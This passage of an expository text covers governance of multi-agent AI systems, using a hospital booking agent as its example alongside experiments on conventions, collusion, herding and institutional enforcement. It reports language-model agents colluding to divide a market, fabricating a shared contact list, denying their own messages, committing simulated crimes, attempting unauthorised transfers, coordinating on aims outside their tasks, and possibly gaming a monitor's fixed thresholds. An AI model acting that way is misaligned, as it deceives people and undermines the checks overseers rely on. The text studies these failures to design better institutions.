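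Override rates don't measure this harm, because doctors are often right to ignore an alert. The research on such alerts is also weaker than the number of studies suggests. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review of 69 studies, found that they mostly did not meet its quality criteria.

The choice between a hard stop and a warning depends on how many flagged orders are justified exceptions and how often doctors override warnings about dangerous ones. In a made-up example, a rule flags 1,000 drug orders, of which 980 are dangerous and 20 are justified exceptions. Suppose that blocking an exception does as much harm as letting a dangerous order through, and that doctors who receive only a warning go ahead with all 20 exceptions. A hard stop then harms 20 patients, while a warning harms 980*b*, where *b* is the share of dangerous orders that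 doctors push through despite it. The warning is better only if *b* is below 20/980, or about 2%. If 100 of the 1,000 orders were justified exceptions, the threshold would be 100/900, or about 11%.

The share *b* is unlikely to stay constant, because every extra warning about a minor matter makes doctors pay less attention to the rest. A hospital that adds many soft stops for small risks may therefore need more hard stops for large ones.

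Intermediate designs block an action but allow it under certain conditions. Some hard stops let the user proceed after consulting a pharmacist or a specialist. Chopra and Singh's driverless cars would have a device that safely disables any car that runs for more than an hour without a roadworthiness certificate, but the owner could override it by declaring an emergency. The hospital could block the booking agent from postponing an operation a second time unless the theatre manager approves, but a manager would have to be reachable at night.

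Regimentation is also limited when a norm concerns a physical state. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) observes that designers can block a command that would violate such a norm but cannot rule out a violation from other causes. For example, the hospital's software can stop the agent from sending a twenty-first patient to a ward with twenty beds, but the ward may still overflow if ambulances bring in more patients and nobody is well enough to go home.

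A hard stop works best for a rule that has few legitimate exceptions, that software can check reliably, and whose breach cannot be undone. Other rules need a way to detect breaches. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) describes systems in which the agents involved detect them, others in which bystanders do, and others that build detection into the infrastructure. The ward nurses are in a good position to notice that the agent has not told them about a change, but only once a patient fails to arrive.

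### Values in the design and values in use

A system may fail to deliver what its designers wanted even if everyone obeys its norms. Van de Poel's work on AI systems distinguishes three senses of a system's values. Intended values are those its designers aim for, and realised values are those its operation actually serves. A system embodies a value if somebody designed parts of it to promote that value and, as a result, it tends to do so when people use it properly.

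A sea dike embodies safety. A badly designed pacemaker doesn't embody well-being, although its designers intended it to. A bread knife can kill someone, but it doesn't embody killing because nobody designed it to kill.

The distinction is useful because each mismatch needs a different fix. Suppose the hospital doesn't want patients to fast needlessly when the booking agent has moved their operations to another day.

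| Mismatch | What happens in the hospital | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Embodied but not realised | The agent promptly tells the ward, but the nurses have muted its messages. | Change how people use the system, perhaps by giving one nurse the job of reading the messages. |
| Intended but not embodied | The agent saves its messages and sends them all in the evening. | Change the design. |
| A harm that nobody foresaw | The agent fills gaps with patients who can come at short notice, so those who live far away wait longest. | Add fair access to the intended values, then change the design. |

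Van de Poel warns that an agent that adapts may lose a value its designers gave it, so the designers have to keep monitoring it. He also notes that most research tries to build values into the agents and more or less neglects the rest of the system. It may be better to start by building values into the rules. In the hospital, a technical norm that sends the ward a message whenever a booking changes would protect patients whichever agent made the change.

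In *On Autonomy, Governance, and Values*, Noriega and Plaza treat values as something to engineer in a cycle of choosing, embedding and assessing. They assume that people can observe the state of the world and judge objectively how far a system satisfies a value. In their example of urban water use, sustainability becomes a target for average consumption per person. The city can pursue it through building standards or subsidies for water-saving devices. It then assesses how well the policy meets its goals, what it costs, and how acceptable it is to each stakeholder. Separate assessments help because a city could meet the target if poor families washed less, and probably only the assessment of acceptability would reveal this.

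Researchers who think that technology and society continually shape each other reject the idea that designers can insert values into a system. They see values as what people consider important, and argue that people attribute values to a system because of its effects. They cite an advertisement for science and engineering jobs designed to be gender-neutral. A social network still showed it to fewer women than men, because it auctioned advertising space and other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. The code contained no preference for men, so the apparent bias came from the auction and the advertisers' behaviour.

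Their harder example is Iron Dome, an Israeli system that intercepts rockets. Its designers intended it to protect Israeli lives. If attackers find a way past it, it stops protecting them even though nobody has changed the software, and it seems odd to claim that the code no longer contains that value. People on the other side of the conflict may also have attributed different values to the system from the start.

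A system's embodied values depend on what it does under normal conditions, so people have to judge which conditions are normal before they can identify those values. They may disagree about that. Van de Poel could reply that the attackers changed only the anti-missile system's realised value, but resourceful attackers are normal for such a system.

Designers can still influence which values people find in a system, and the critics go too far if they mean to deny this. For example, the social network could limit how unevenly it distributes job advertisements, and more women would probably see them. But designers can't control how other people will respond to the system or judge it. An assessment before deployment is best understood as a prediction that needs checking in real use, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check.

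### Where the rules are silent

No set of norms covers every situation. The computer scientist Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield explained this in 2018 by comparing the objectives that people give to AI systems with incomplete contracts. The parties to a contract can't foresee every circumstance, and writing down even those they can foresee would cost too much. If 20 yes-or-no facts could affect a booking, a complete theatre handbook would have to cover more than a million combinations (2²⁰).

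Gaps can also arise because the parties disagree about a point and leave it open to get on with the work, or because they have no way of checking compliance. Other gaps develop over time. *An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (2024) describes a life cycle in which changing conditions can make a norm invalid or ineffective, until agents forget it.

Human contracts work despite their gaps because law and culture supply implied terms. A contract to paint a house doesn't have to forbid the painter from throwing the furniture out of the window. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield proposed research on AI that could similarly use the institutions around it to fill the gaps in its instructions.

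Suppose a neighbouring hospital loses power one night and asks the booking agent for a theatre. The handbook puts emergencies before planned operations but has no rule for other hospitals' patients. If the agent treats the missing rule as a prohibition, it will refuse and a patient may die, but if it treats it as permission, it may give away a theatre that one of its own hospital's surgeons is about to need. Under Singh's rule, no action inside a system occurs without authorisation. This makes sense for database access but is less helpful for a request that nobody anticipated.

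The agent could start by looking for an implied term. The purpose of the emergency rule, the duties of the medical profession and how the hospital has handled similar requests all suggest that the patient should count as an emergency. The agent could then consider how easily people could reverse each action. Holding an empty theatre for twenty minutes is easy to reverse, but cancelling a surgeon's operation may not be. A sensible agent would therefore hold the theatre and call the manager. If nobody answered, it would do what its role allowed for the patient at greatest risk and report what it had done.

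The hospital can then decide whether to write a new rule. Singh gives a similar example from a network for ocean research. A researcher who has agreed not to publish joint results alone discovers a severe algae bloom and tells the press. The network excuses the breach because the researcher was protecting public health. If such cases recur, the network's members could add a written exception to the rule.

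When an agent fills gaps from implied terms, its language model may supply a plausible custom from hospitals in another country without the staff realising. It may also settle a question that people had deliberately left open. Asking the manager avoids both problems, but one who receives forty questions a night will soon approve everything, just as doctors come to dismiss their alerts. The hospital can start with an agent that asks often, and let it decide particular kinds of case once the manager has seen how it handles them.

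### Whose values count

Some gaps remain even after an agent has learned all it can about people's preferences. *Hard choices in artificial intelligence* (Dobbe, Krendl Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) distinguishes normative uncertainty, where a standard exists but the agent hasn't learned it, from normative indeterminacy, where nobody has agreed on a standard. The booking agent can learn from records that children's surgeons operate on the youngest patients first. But if the hospital has never decided whether a long wait can outweigh a more serious illness, somebody has to decide, because more data on what patients want won't settle the matter.

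It is often unclear whose values researchers are using. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on the social side of AI alignment, drawn from an archive of research on language technology. They looked for four things in the papers, which are easy to confuse when someone asks the hospital's agent to "respect patients' values":

- The alignment target is the behaviour that people want from the system, such as spreading cancellations fairly.
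- The normative concept is the standard behind it. This could be the patients' preferences, the hospital's norms or a moral judgement about fairness.
- The method is how developers build and test for the behaviour, perhaps by comparing the agent's decisions with patients' answers to a survey.
- The theoretical framework justifies these choices, including why the answers of these particular patients should count.

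In Dönmez and Falenska's review, the most common label for a paper's target was "underspecified". Papers often failed to define the population whose values they meant and rarely used theory to justify their choices. The annotators assigned the targets from titles and abstracts, so some papers were probably clearer in the main text. But a closer reading of selected papers, including all those on values, morals and culture, showed similar confusion. The review covers only English-language papers from one research community.

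Separating the four would help the hospital notice, for instance, that its waiting-room survey misses people who are too ill to come. Dönmez and Falenska acknowledge, however, that greater precision doesn't establish which values should govern a system. Chopra and Singh's definition has the same limit. The hospital can use it to check whether its outcomes match a set of values, but not whether it has chosen the right set.

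One approach is to let people choose for themselves. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI systems to support human flourishing, but worry about systems that push hidden values on users and present this as kindness. They contrast "consented guidance", in which users authorise a system to help them live up to their own longer-term goals, with "technocratic imposition", in which someone else sets those goals. They also favour many legitimate centres of oversight rather than one.

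Consent works well for a personal assistant, whose user can ask it to discourage late-night shopping and change the instruction later. It is less useful for the booking agent, because giving an operating theatre slot to one patient takes it away from others. No patient can consent on behalf of the rest, so the patients need a way to decide together.

Consulting stakeholders, the usual proposal, can hide differences in power. The hospital decides whom to invite, what to ask and when to end the consultation. Surgeons can refuse to use a system they dislike, while patients who object to it still need their operations. If the hospital then announces that it has consulted everyone, the surgeons' preferences may look like a shared agreement, and patients may find it harder to object than if nobody had asked them. In Amsterdam, the Participation Council influenced the details of Smart Check, but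 the pilot went ahead despite the council's objection to the whole experiment.

Dobbe and colleagues accept that stakeholders differ in political power as well as interests. They propose giving people channels to help shape the criteria for design decisions. They argue that deliberation should itself be a goal of AI safety, not merely a procedure for achieving it. Abandoning consultation would leave the imbalance in place, because the hospital and its surgeons would decide alone.

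This reply is convincing only if the weaker party can change something that the stronger one wants to keep. Singh's kinds of norm differ in how far they allow this. A hospital that invites a patients' council to comment authorises it to speak. If the hospital also commits to answering every objection in writing, the council can at least expose poor reasons. If the hospital gives the council the power to suspend a booking rule until the board has voted on it, the surgeons have to negotiate.

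A council with such a power could block an urgent change or speak only for its most vocal members. The power also depends on whoever granted it. Unless the law or a contract protects the council, a hospital board could abolish it after an inconvenient decision, so the board keeps most of the power.

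## Collective behaviour and the institutions that shape it

A patients' council can vote against a written rule, but a habit that a group of AI agents has fallen into is harder to challenge because nobody proposed it. Such habits are examples of emergent behaviour, a pattern in a group that nobody specified for any of its members. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* defines the term more strictly, as behaviour of the whole that arises through interaction and that nobody can deduce or explain from the behaviour of the individual components.

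That definition excludes too much, because whether a pattern is emergent depends on where it comes from, not on whether people expected it. On the two roads, the drivers' agents all crowd onto one road although congestion is no agent's goal. This congestion is emergent, but anyone who knows how the agents choose can calculate it in advance. A booking agent that reads 4/3 as 3 April instead of 4 March may surprise everybody, but its mistake is not emergent, because it would make the same one if it never interacted with another agent.

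The hospital can find the date error by testing the agent alone, but it has to run the agents together to find an emergent pattern. It can then check whether the pattern comes from their interaction by cutting the link between them and seeing if the pattern disappears.

### How a group settles on a convention

A convention is an arbitrary practice that a whole group shares, such as shaking hands. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) used an exercise called the naming game to study how conventions form among language-model agents. They repeatedly drew two agents at random from a group of 24 and had each pick one of ten letters as a name. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and its prompt did not mention that it belonged to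 a group.

With three of the four models, the whole group was using one name by about the fifteenth round. The oldest model took longer. Groups of 200 agents also reached agreement. Agents almost always kept their name after a match and switched after a failure, so a name that got slightly ahead produced more matches, which gained it more users.

The winning name was less predictable. When only Q and M were available, agents built on Llama 3.1 chose each about equally often on their first turn, but their groups favoured M. The bias came from how agents chose after trying both names. Agents that had failed first with M and then with Q chose M next 85% of the time, while those that had failed first with Q and then with M chose Q only 45% of the time. Testing single agents on their first turn would have shown no bias.

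Ashery and colleagues also added agents that always used a rival name. The share of these agents needed to convert the rest of the group ranged from 2% to 67%, depending on the model and the name the group had already adopted.

Every group consisted of copies of one model from 2023 or 2024, and the researchers rewarded the agents for choosing the same meaningless letter. A hospital therefore can't use the experiment to predict how often its own agents will form conventions. But booking agents and suppliers' agents also benefit from agreeing on, for example, what "urgent" means, so the results give the hospital a reason to look for biases in the group as well as in each agent.

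### Herding and collusion

Herding happens when members of a group copy one another instead of judging for themselves. It can happen even if each member acts sensibly. Suppose the agents of 25 hospitals decide in turn whether a new supplier is reliable. Each has private evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and each can see the earlier verdicts. If the first two agents agree, the third does best to follow them even if its own evidence disagrees, because their two verdicts outweigh its one piece of evidence, and every later agent is in the same position.

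The first two agents are both right 49% of the time and both wrong 9% of the time. If they disagree, their verdicts cancel out and the next two agents start afresh. The group therefore ends up wrong in about 9/(9 + 49), or 16%, of cases. If the 25 agents had judged separately and then voted, the majority would have been wrong in only about 2% of cases.

Collusion can also arise without any agreement. In *Institutional AI* (2026), Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues studied this in a Cournot market, a standard economic model in which firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. Two agents each ran a firm that could make two products. The researchers set out to replicate a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues, in which each firm could make one product for 40 a unit and the other for 50, and its rival's costs were reversed. The price of each product was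 100 − *Q*/2, where *Q* is the total quantity.

If each firm responds as well as it can to the other's output, it makes about 47 units of its cheap product and 27 of the other. Both products then sell for about 63, and each firm earns about 1,444 a round. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheap product and none of the other, both products sell for 70 and each firm earns 1,800. Either firm could earn another 200 for one round by also making its rival's product, but the rival would probably retaliate. Two agents designed only to maximise profit, and able to see past results, may therefore end up dividing the market without communicating.

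Lin and colleagues' agents divided the market in all ten reported runs with these costs. They often settled on about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If both firms did this, each favouring a different product, 85 units of each product reached the market at a price of 57.50, lower than under ordinary competition. A divided market is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove that buyers are paying more.

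### Watching agents for weeks and months

Herding also occurs outside worked examples. The AI Village, a project of the research group AI Digest, gives agents from competing companies their own computers, internet access and a shared chat. Tekofsky reports in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the project's team set 16 goals for 19 models from April to December 2025. While the agents were organising an event, one of them invented a list of 93 contacts. The others accepted that the list existed, so one agent's error became an emergent shared belief, and the group lost more than eight hours to it.

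In a contest to complete as many computer games as possible, agents announced in a shared chat which games they were beating. Others switched to those games and scored higher than they would have alone. When the researchers repeated the contest without the chat, agents stayed with whatever game they had started. This kind of comparison can show that a pattern depends on interaction.

By 2026 the Village had 27 agents running eight hours a day. Kozobarich followed it as an outside observer in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. In a game with secret saboteurs, one agent announced in the chat that it was a saboteur and then denied saying so. Unlike the agents in the supplier example, the Village agents had a record that could settle the question. Another agent produced the timestamped message, but the group still lost confidence in its own records, and the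 agent that had first noticed the confession apologised. Kozobarich concludes that agents treat agreement itself as evidence.

The Village resembles real deployments in that its agents use the real internet and deal with strangers, but it is a poor guide to what causes their behaviour. Tekofsky calls its events "existence proofs", because each model has only one copy there, with one accumulated memory. AI Digest's *More capable AI, less money raised* likewise does not conclude from a disappointing fundraiser in 2026 that the newer models were worse at raising money. Tekofsky also reports that in a few trials a single agent was typically about as effective as the whole Village, so a company should check whether it needs more than one agent.

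Simulated worlds give researchers more control. *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) ran five copies of a town for 15 days, each with ten agents. The agents could talk, trade, steal, punch one another and burn down buildings. They could also pass laws with 70% of the vote. All five towns had the same written rules against theft and violence, and only the underlying models differed.

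| Model running the agents | Alive after 15 days | Violence | Use of government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | None | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | Extreme | A few proposals |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Extreme | Moderate |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | Low | No votes |
| A mixture of all four | 3 | Medium | The most votes, with many against |

Angelo (2026) reported in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* that the agents in the Grok town committed about 180 crimes and died out within four days. Survival is a poor measure of success, though, because nobody died in the Gemini town but crimes accumulated throughout the run. The Claude agents voted almost unanimously, which may mean that they rarely examined proposals critically.

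The table shows one run per town. Akkil and colleagues say they ran each version several times, and the numbers varied but the general outcome was the same. Their result is good evidence that written rules can have very different effects on different models. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because the town didn't enforce its rules. Agents could report a crime at the police station, but nothing happened to the offender.

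Real agents have also organised themselves in ways their developers did not want. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations coordinated on aims outside their assigned tasks. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (Törnberg, 2026) uses this case to introduce its argument for studying institutions experimentally.

### The same agents under different rules

To measure an institution's effect, researchers have to keep the agents the same and change the rules. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues did this in their market by comparing three regimes. In the first, the agents pursued profit. In the second, their prompts also banned collusion. The third used a governance graph.

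In a companion paper with the same main title, *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) describe a governance graph as a specification of who can act, what others can observe, which actions have a cost, and how evidence is recorded and reviewed. In the market, the graph was a published diagram of a firm's possible standings (active, warned, fined or suspended) and the permitted moves between them, including ways back to good standing. One program checked the firms' output for signs of a divided market, and another imposed only the penalties in the graph. Fines rose from 35% of a round's profit to 75% and then 100%.

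| Regime | Runs with severe collusion | Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 50.0% | 3.10 |
| Written ban | 44.4% | 3.02 |
| Governance graph with penalties | 5.6% | 1.82 |

Each regime had 90 runs, spread over six pairings of models. The penalties worked for every pairing, but the written ban reduced the score for a pair of Grok agents and raised it for a pair of GPT-5 Mini agents.

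In the theory behind the graph, colluding stops being worthwhile when *pS* ≥ Δπ, where *p* is the probability of a penalty, *S* is its cost and Δπ is the gain from colluding. In the worked example, collusion gains each firm 356 a round. A fine of 35% of 1,800 is 630, so it deters a firm that expects to pay it at least 56% of the time. If the fine is 75%, a probability of 26% is enough. The program issued 427 fines, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one warning or penalty, so the graph was correcting the agents as well as deterring them.

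A weakness of this result is that the program detected collusion using much the same measures of market division that the researchers used to score it. The agents could therefore have learned to stay below the thresholds while restricting competition in some other way. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that agents may game fixed thresholds.

Written rules worked much better in *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026). An agent had to send a confidential file to a specialist inside or outside its organisation, and could use the outside one only with approval. Agents that did not know of this restriction breached it in 46 of 384 episodes. A brief written rule reduced this to 27, and a detailed one to zero. Software that blocked unauthorised transfers also prevented every breach, but agents attempted one in 51 episodes. In 44 of these, they went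 on to finish the task properly.

Different stakes probably explain much of the contrast with the market. The agent with the file could get approval and still earn 9 points instead of 10, and the rule specified exactly what it must not do. In the worked example, a firm that obeyed the ban on collusion would give up about a fifth of its profit, and no single decision about output clearly broke the ban. The file experiment had only one agent making decisions, so it can't show whether a written rule would stop a group from gradually developing a bad pattern of behaviour.

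In a separate experiment by Abdullah X, four agents drew on a shared resource under a cap. Telling them the cap changed how much they requested, even though the cap itself stayed the same. This complicates the market result, because the firms under the governance graph faced the threat of a fine but also received an update on their standing every round, and some of the improvement may have come from the updates.

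In these experiments the researchers wrote the rules, but in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), some groups of agents could propose laws, in the form of short computer programs, and vote on them. Each group of five agents shared a fishery for up to 12 rounds, and each agent needed seven units of fish a round. The fish left in the lake doubled each round, up to the lake's capacity. With a capacity of 100, the agents could take 50 units a round indefinitely and needed only 35.

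Language-model agents have a poor record in such games. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed to preserve the resource in GovSim, the earlier experiment that Rehm adapted. In Rehm's version, 75% of groups that could make laws completed all the rounds without anyone starving, compared with 52.5% of groups without laws. Each figure comes from 40 runs across eight models, and the difference is not statistically significant after Rehm corrects for making six such comparisons.

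Self-government barely helped when fish were scarce, and only one of 40 self-governing groups avoided starvation. With the lake's capacity reduced to 56, the sustainable catch was 28, enough for four agents but not five. Across all conditions, agents often proposed laws that would exile a member, but they passed only 1.6% of those whose preview named that member.

When Rehm gave the groups a starting treasury of 100 units, 11 of 40 avoided starvation, and ten of those kept all five members. Letting the agents reason for longer also saved 11 groups, but all of them survived by reducing their membership. The two changes would therefore look equally good if judged by survival rate alone. The treasury also shows a limit of rules, since dividing a scarce supply of fish doesn't increase it.

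In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) rebuilt Emergence World, the violent town, with added enforcement and ran it 79 times using only Grok agents. Some runs used regimentation, in which software blocked crimes before they took effect. No crimes occurred under the strict version because the software made them impossible. Other runs used regulation, in which agents could commit crimes but others could report them and have the offender punished.

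When victims could report from anywhere, a signed record of every action proved 92% of reports, compared with 42% with witnesses alone. But punishment did not change offenders' behaviour. Half the time, a punished agent committed another crime within about one simulated hour.

That finding rests largely on one agent, whose prompt encouraged crime and which received 54 of the 57 punishments in the study. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also designed the record system they were testing, although they registered their plans in advance and reported every run. A penalty can deter an agent only if it takes away something the agent is pursuing. The market result may differ because the firms' agents were instructed to maximise profit, which a fine reduces.

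### Which institutional designs make predictions

Most of these rules have precedents in human communities. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied how fishing villages, herders and farmers who share irrigation water look after a common resource. In *Governing the Commons* (1990) she identified eight features of arrangements that lasted. Applied to the regional blood bank, where each hospital's agent reserves too much blood, they would require roughly the following:

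1. Clear boundaries: everyone knows which hospitals may draw on the bank.
2. Rules that fit local conditions: the limit on reservations reflects how much blood local donors give.
3. A say for those affected: the hospitals can help to change the limit.
4. Monitoring: someone answerable to the hospitals compares what each one reserves with what it uses.
5. Graduated sanctions: a first breach costs little and repeated breaches cost more.
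6. Cheap ways to settle disputes: two hospitals that want the same unit of blood can get a quick decision.
7. Recognition from above: the health ministry lets the hospitals make such rules.
8. Nested levels: the region runs its own bank within a national system.

Ostrom also distinguished three levels of rules, as Törnberg explains. Operational rules govern everyday conduct, such as how much blood an agent may reserve. Collective-choice rules determine how people change operational rules, and constitutional rules determine who has the authority to take part. Rehm's fishery let agents make operational rules but fixed the other two levels in advance.

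Törnberg proposes seven principles for AI institutions, drawing on Ostrom, organisational theory and research into how groups acquire knowledge. The main example is science done by AI agents. Each principle comes with a question for experiments.

| Principle | Question to test |
|---|---|
| Members contribute to what they use | Does an obligation to contribute produce useful work or superficial compliance? |
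| Authority is accountable and open to challenge | Can good performance earn an agent authority without concentrating power? |
| Different functions are separate | Does judging quality separately from allocating resources make decisions more reliable? |
| Perspectives are diverse and independent | When do diversity and shared information help agents find errors? |
| Criticism leads to correction | Can constant scrutiny correct errors without creating too much noise? |
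| People set the direction and agents choose the method | Can human goals guide agents without preventing open-ended discovery? |
| The institution learns and adapts | How do written rules and informal habits together affect results? |

Törnberg proposes answering such questions by giving matched populations of agents different rules. Törnberg also runs MoltJournal, a journal for AI researchers built on several of the principles, and presents it as an illustration rather than evidence. The principles don't yet predict much, because most of the questions leave the answer open. To turn them into predictions, someone has to state an expected result, for example that reviewers who can't see one another's verdicts will catch more errors.

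*Governance by Design* takes a more comprehensive approach, based on the sociologist Talcott Parsons's theory that every viable society must secure resources, pursue collective goals, hold its members together and preserve its values. The paper divides each of these functions into four, which gives sixteen institutions, including courts, education and a body for raising investment. It then breaks these down into 64 yes-or-no checks, applies them to OpenClaw, an open network of agents on the internet, and finds evidence for at most 19% of the checks.

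This blueprint is difficult to test. OpenClaw had more than two million monthly users despite lacking most of the sixteen institutions, which might suggest that many of them are unnecessary, but a defender could reply that OpenClaw is not yet a viable society. Unless someone defines viability without counting institutions, no network could refute the theory. The paper calls the framework a "design specification" and not a "behavioral prediction". The framework may still be useful as a checklist, since designers could easily forget to provide a way to settle disputes.

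Ostrom's features are easier to test. If they carry over to agents, a fishery with graduated sanctions should outlast an otherwise identical one without them. The most precise prediction comes from governance graphs. Collusion should return when the fine, or the chance of paying it, falls below a level that can be calculated. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues used only one schedule of fines in their main comparison, so this prediction still needs testing.

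### What changes when the members are software

Ostrom's evidence came from people, and language-model agents seem to respond differently in at least one case. In a public goods game, four players decide in each of ten rounds how many tokens to put into a common pot. Among people, last-round contributions are about 12 tokens higher when players can pay to punish one another. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports that the same option lowered the contributions of language-model agents by between 0.25 and 2.32 tokens.

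The agents that punished others for no good reason tended to target the most conspicuous contributor from the start, without regard to what had happened before. Being punished in one round also had little connection to punishing others in the next. These findings are a reason to doubt that agents will police one another as villagers do. They matter less for an institution like the governance graph, where a program applies the penalties by a fixed rule.

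Software agents also don't naturally keep the same name and memory from year to year, as people do. Törnberg points out that operators can copy agents, replace them or run them under changing identities, which weakens both reputation and punishment. The loss of a reputation can deter an agent only up to the cost of getting a new one. Suppose a supplier's agent can gain £300 by cheating a hospital, but will lose £5,000 of future business if the hospital tells everyone. The agent is better off being honest. But if its operator can bring it back under a new name for £20, cheating yields a net gain of £280.

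Other members could distrust every newcomer or demand a deposit of more than £300. Either measure would restore the deterrent, but it would also burden honest newcomers. An operator could also use copies to control a vote. If it ran three of the five agents in Rehm's fishery, it could pass any law, even though the vote would look like a majority decision. Restoring an agent from a backup made before it was punished also erases whatever it learned from the punishment.

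Copies of one model are also likely to make the same mistakes. In the supplier example, a vote among 25 agents that judge separately is right about 98% of the time. If the 25 agents are copies that always make mistakes on the same cases, the vote is right only 70% of the time, the same as a single agent. Törnberg recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different families of models, and recording each reviewer's verdict before that reviewer sees the others.

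Using different models does not solve every collective problem, however. In Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' market, firms run by different companies' models colluded about as much as firms run by the same model. Diversity helps when agents share a blind spot, but it does little when each agent has independently learned that collusion is profitable.

To address the problem of copied identities, Törnberg proposes attaching obligations to the people or organisations that operate the agents, and recording what each agent did and which model it used. This removes most of the advantage of a new name. The supplier still owes the hospital money after deleting the agent that cheated, so it has a reason to change how its next agent behaves. Limiting each operator to one vote would also stop anyone from gaining votes by making copies.

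The answer depends on identifying the operator. The problem returns if an operator can set up a new company as easily as a new agent, and a fine does little to deter an operator with no money. Identifying operators also does not prevent their agents from making the same mistakes if many operators rent the same model.

Reliable records matter as much as knowing which organisation an agent belongs to. In their last study, Hyland-Wood and colleagues assigned the agents to three organisations and let one of them run the system that checked everyone's actions. When that organisation was honest, there were no crimes. When it cheated, the system let through 71 crimes by the organisation's own agents, upheld none of the 42 complaints against them, and upheld all 55 of the organisation's false accusations against others. Everybody knew which organisation each agent belonged to, but this didn't help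 while the offending organisation controlled the evidence.

When each organisation could check a shared record for itself, the same cheating led to no crimes or false convictions in ten runs. The agents had no way to attack the record system, so the study doesn't show how secure it would be against a determined opponent. When the central system was dishonest, the agents did little to protect themselves. They kept filing reports that had no effect, and none proposed removing an agent of the organisation that cheated, although the rules allowed it.

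## Safety and accountability in the whole system

Reliable records help when an organisation cheats, but people can also be harmed when everyone is honest and all the equipment works. A local rental company in Washington state once fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. The device was triggered when the cars travelled on ferries, and the ferries came to a standstill because drivers could not get the cars off.

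In the car example from *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), no part of the car failed. The device would have passed a test against its specification, though one could call it faulty because its designers forgot about ferries. In system safety, the branch of engineering that Leveson helped to establish, accidents come from missing or inadequate constraints on how parts interact, as well as from broken parts. A constraint is a condition that has to hold, such as a minimum distance between aircraft.

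Older methods estimate how often each part fails and combine the estimates. If a battery and its smoke-removal system each fail once in 1,000 flights, independently of each other, both fail together once in a million flights. But if a failing battery also cuts the power to the smoke-removal system, both fail once in 1,000 flights. Leveson and Thomas describe a similar fault that occurred in an aircraft in 2013. The manufacturer had expected its battery cells to vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks.

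*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies Leveson's distinction between reliability and safety to AI. A very accurate facial recognition system can be dangerous if its owner uses it to persecute people. Weather forecasts for aviation are often wrong, but flying is still safe enough because pilots get live measurements and know how to respond to sudden changes.

### A hazard analysis of the booking agent

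System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for finding missing constraints before an accident. It starts with what the people involved are not willing to lose. For the hospital with the booking agent, this might include patients' health and privacy, and time in the operating theatres.

The analysts then list hazards, which are states of the system that will lead to a loss if conditions outside it are bad enough. A hazard must be something the designers can influence, so at a nuclear power station the hazard is a release of radioactive material, not the wind that carries it towards a town. Suppose the hospital's surgeons want patients to stop taking a blood thinner five days before an operation. One hazard is that a patient reaches the operating table with the drug still active. Inverting this hazard gives the constraint that no operation may start until the drug has worn off,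 unless the surgeon has accepted the risk.

Next, the analysts draw a control structure, a diagram of who directs whom and what feedback they get in return. The theatre manager gives the agent its rules and sees the schedule. The agent books theatres, sees which are free and tells the ward about changes. A clinic phones patients to tell them when to stop their blood thinners, using a list of operation dates that it prints every Monday. Directing someone doesn't guarantee obedience. For example, air traffic controllers direct pilots, but a pilot may refuse an instruction that would endanger the aircraft.

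The analysts then ask when each instruction in the diagram would be unsafe. This can happen in four ways, which Leveson and Thomas illustrate with an aircraft's automatic brakes.

| Why the instruction is unsafe | Automatic brakes | Booking agent |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing | They don't brake after landing. | It doesn't move a planned operation when an emergency patient needs the theatre. |
| It does harm in this situation | They brake during take-off. | It brings an operation forward from Friday to Wednesday for a patient on blood thinners. |
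| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | They brake too late after touchdown. | It postpones an operation after the patient has started fasting. |
| It stops too soon or lasts too long | They release before the aircraft has slowed down. | It stops holding a theatre before the emergency patient arrives. |

These four categories are provably complete, as Leveson and Thomas say, but the entries under them are not, because someone still has to think of each one, such as blood thinners.

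Finally, the analysts look for causes. When the agent brings the operation forward from Friday to Wednesday, the theatre is free, the surgeon agrees, the patient is pleased and the ward hears about it within ten minutes. The clinic telephones on the day it had planned, which is now only three days before the operation instead of five. Everyone has followed the rules, but the agent doesn't tell the clinic about new dates and the clinic doesn't tell the agent about drugs.

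If the hospital tested the agent alone on a copy of the theatre database, this booking would count as a success. A capable agent might ask about medication, and a good test would reward that, but the clinic's list would still show Friday. The hospital therefore needs a rule that nobody brings an operation forward until the clinic has confirmed when the patient will stop the drug.

A nurse might well discover the problem on Wednesday morning by asking the patient. STPA still counts the hazard because safeguards may fail. This makes the analysis thorough, but it produces long lists without probabilities, so the hospital has to decide which items deserve attention. Leveson and Thomas suggest ranking them by the losses they could cause.

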